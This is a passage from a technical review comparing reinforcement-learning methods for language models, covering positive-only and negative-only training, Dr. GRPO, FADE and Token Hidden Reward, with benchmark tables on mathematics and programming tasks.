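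The two-response example from the start, with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6 between them, shows how large this part can be:

| Part of the update | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Push on everything sampled | +1.1 | +2.6 |
| Positive-only, total | +1.0 | +1.2 |

Positive-only training makes the correct response more likely here, but only through the part of the update that ignores correctness, and the incorrect response gains even more. The update in the one-step test splits the same way, so some of the extra likelihood that correct responses gained there under positive-only training must have come from the part that would have raised any sampled response. That portion of the gain is not evidence that the model had learned more.

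### When rewards or penalties should dominate

Decugis and colleagues tested the balance between rewards and penalties by dividing the penalties in Dr. GRPO by a constant δ, so a larger δ means weaker penalties. They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems after supervised training on worked solutions. The model's entropy collapsed when rewards dominated and rose when penalties dominated.

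Part of their explanation concerns tokens the model did not sample. Each reward slightly lowers the logits of those tokens and each penalty slightly raises them, so the effects cancel if the advantages sum to zero. If penalties dominate, the logits of all unsampled tokens rise slightly, including those of tokens that make no sense. This increase is negligible under plain gradient descent, but Adam rescales small gradients and can make it as large as an ordinary update. That would explain the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw, although the mismatch between programs could also have contributed.

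Decugis and colleagues advise starting with equal masses and strengthening the penalties only if entropy collapses. They think smaller models need stronger penalties because their correct responses rely on a few brittle patterns, and reinforcing these speeds up the collapse. They used δ between 0.3 and 0.5 for a 7B model and 0.8 for a 32B model. The solve rate determines which prompts should get the most weight, but it doesn't affect the choice of δ.

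Their method, FADE, adjusts both during training. On a prompt with solve rate p, the positive mass is p(1 − p)^α and the negative mass is the same divided by δ. If P is the recent average solve rate over all prompts, α is (1 − P)/P, which puts the largest mass on prompts whose solve rate equals P. With δ at 1, an average of 0.1 and an average of 0.9 give very different results:

| Average solve rate P | α | Mass on a prompt with p = 0.1 | Mass on a prompt with p = 0.9 |
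|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.039 | 0.0000000009 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.099 | 0.70 |

FADE gives almost no mass to easy problems when the model solves few problems overall. Once the model solves most of them, an easy prompt gets seven times the mass of a hard one, on the reasoning that the problems still unsolved by then are probably faulty or too hard for the model.

FADE sets δ to 1 plus the current entropy minus a target, and keeps the result between 0.3 and 1. If the target is 1.0 and entropy has fallen to 0.5, δ is 0.5 and the penalties double. The prompt with p = 0.1 in the first row would then have a positive mass of 0.039 and a negative mass of 0.077. Because δ never exceeds 1, the rewards never outweigh the penalties.

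On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, FADE solved 40.7 per cent of problems when allowed one answer and 68.2 per cent when allowed 100, while Dr. GRPO solved 37.4 and 62.5 per cent. But a version of FADE with α fixed at 2 and equal masses reached 40.3 and 66.0 per cent, and it matched FADE on the larger v5 set, so most of the gain came from choosing which prompts to emphasise. Doubling the penalties throughout, with δ fixed at 0.5, gave 35.7 and 60.5 per cent, slightly below Dr. GRPO on both measures.

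### Token Hidden Reward

Weighting a whole response treats its good steps and its mistakes alike. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends the NTHR score to also cover tokens in correct responses. It reverses the score's sign for tokens in incorrect responses, because GRPO penalizes those tokens. The sign of a token's Token Hidden Reward (THR) indicates whether a GRPO update on that token makes the correct responses more likely (positive) or less likely (negative), and its size estimates how strong the effect is.

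In the earlier "plus" and "minus" example, the correct response wrote "plus". If the hidden states match exactly, another token at the same point contributes:

| Token | In another correct response | In an incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| "plus" | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| "minus" | −0.48 | +0.48 |

Two correct responses can therefore hold each other back where they take different routes.

Most tokens have a THR close to zero. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on tokens with a THR far from zero, average accuracy was 34.8 per cent, the same as with GRPO on all tokens. Their full method also multiplies the advantage of each of these tokens by 1 + κ if its THR is positive and by 1 − κ if it is negative. Setting κ to 0.1 gives factors of 1.1 and 0.9, which favours the likelihood of correct responses. Setting κ to −0.1 swaps the two factors, which leaves more probability for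 other answers.

The first column of scores below shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks when the model always picks its most likely next token. The other two columns show averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC with randomly sampled answers.

| Model and method | Most likely answer | 1 sampled answer | 256 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 34.8 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| 1.5B, κ = 0.1 | 36.3 | 18.1 | 73.6 |
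| 1.5B, κ = −0.1 | 36.4 | 21.9 | 76.7 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.7 | 28.6 | 79.2 |
| 7B, κ = 0.1 | 46.8 | 26.6 | 76.9 |
| 7B, κ = −0.1 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 80.0 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that a positive κ improves single-answer accuracy and a negative one improves pass@k. The evidence for the first claim is weak. On the 7B model, the gain with κ = 0.1 came from nine questions on the three small benchmarks, while the average on the three larger ones fell slightly. On the 1.5B model, κ = −0.1 did as well as κ = 0.1. On both models, κ = 0.1 lowered the accuracy of a single randomly sampled answer. That measure is more reliable on these small benchmarks because it averages 256 answers to each question.

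The advantage of a negative κ at 256 answers is more consistent, though it also amounts to only a few questions. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score at 256 answers was 47.2 per cent with GRPO and 57.0 per cent with κ at −0.2. Selecting tokens without reweighting them gave 54.4 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on favouring one direction.

### Why the results differ

The studies' findings on positive-only training are largely consistent. In the next table, the last column shows GRPO for the first two studies and Dr. GRPO for the third. The figures for Zhu and colleagues are averages over their three benchmarks.

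| Study | Model | Measure | Positive-only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, 1 answer | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, 256 answers | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics, most likely answer | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| Decugis and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench v5, 1 answer | 40.7 | 52.6 |
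| Decugis and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench v5, 100 answers | 69.8 | 80.6 |

The loss from removing incorrect answers is small in the short mathematics runs when the model gives one answer per problem. It is larger when the model gives many answers, or after the 17,500 steps that Decugis and colleagues used. The weighting may matter too. Deng and colleagues set GRPO's negative advantages to zero and kept the rest, so a prompt with a solve rate of 0.9 had a positive mass of 0.30. With a fixed weight of 1, as in the other two studies, the mass is 0.90, and training keeps reinforcing what the model already does well.

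Search agents are an exception. REINFORCE amounts to positive-only training in that setting, and it did about as well as GRPO and remained stable. Dropping the penalties for incorrect answers may be worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, when they are likely to make training fail.

Studies disagree more about negative-only training. Zhu and colleagues found it better than GRPO at 256 answers per question. Deng and colleagues, using the 1.5B model, found it worse. It averaged 19.5 per cent against GRPO's 21.3 at one answer, and 69.5 against 72.5 at 256. Tang and colleagues found that it failed on two of their three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model that both Zhu and Tang tested, both groups found that it improved on the starting model, and Tang and colleagues found it about as good as DAPO at 32 answers.

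Training length probably explains some of the rest. Zhu and colleagues saw negative-only training deteriorate after hundreds of updates, while Tang and colleagues made at least 4,800 updates and Deng and colleagues made 1,280. The penalties also differed in size. At a solve rate of 0.1, a fixed penalty of −1 gives a negative mass of 0.90, but GRPO's advantages give 0.30. When every response in the group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are zero. Deng and colleagues' version therefore learned much less from hard questions. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

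Raising the likelihood of sampled correct responses is therefore not a reliable way to improve a model. Positive-only training raises this likelihood most in the one-step test, but it rarely improves accuracy and usually reduces diversity. Giving moderately more weight to the penalties on incorrect responses worked better in several mathematics experiments, although it should make the likelihood of correct responses rise less.

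The nearly correct answers that seem to cause much of the problem may also be the most useful to learn from. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found that nearly correct answers give a substantially stronger learning signal than random wrong ones. This is a reason to reduce selected penalties, as NTHR does, instead of leaving them out of training.
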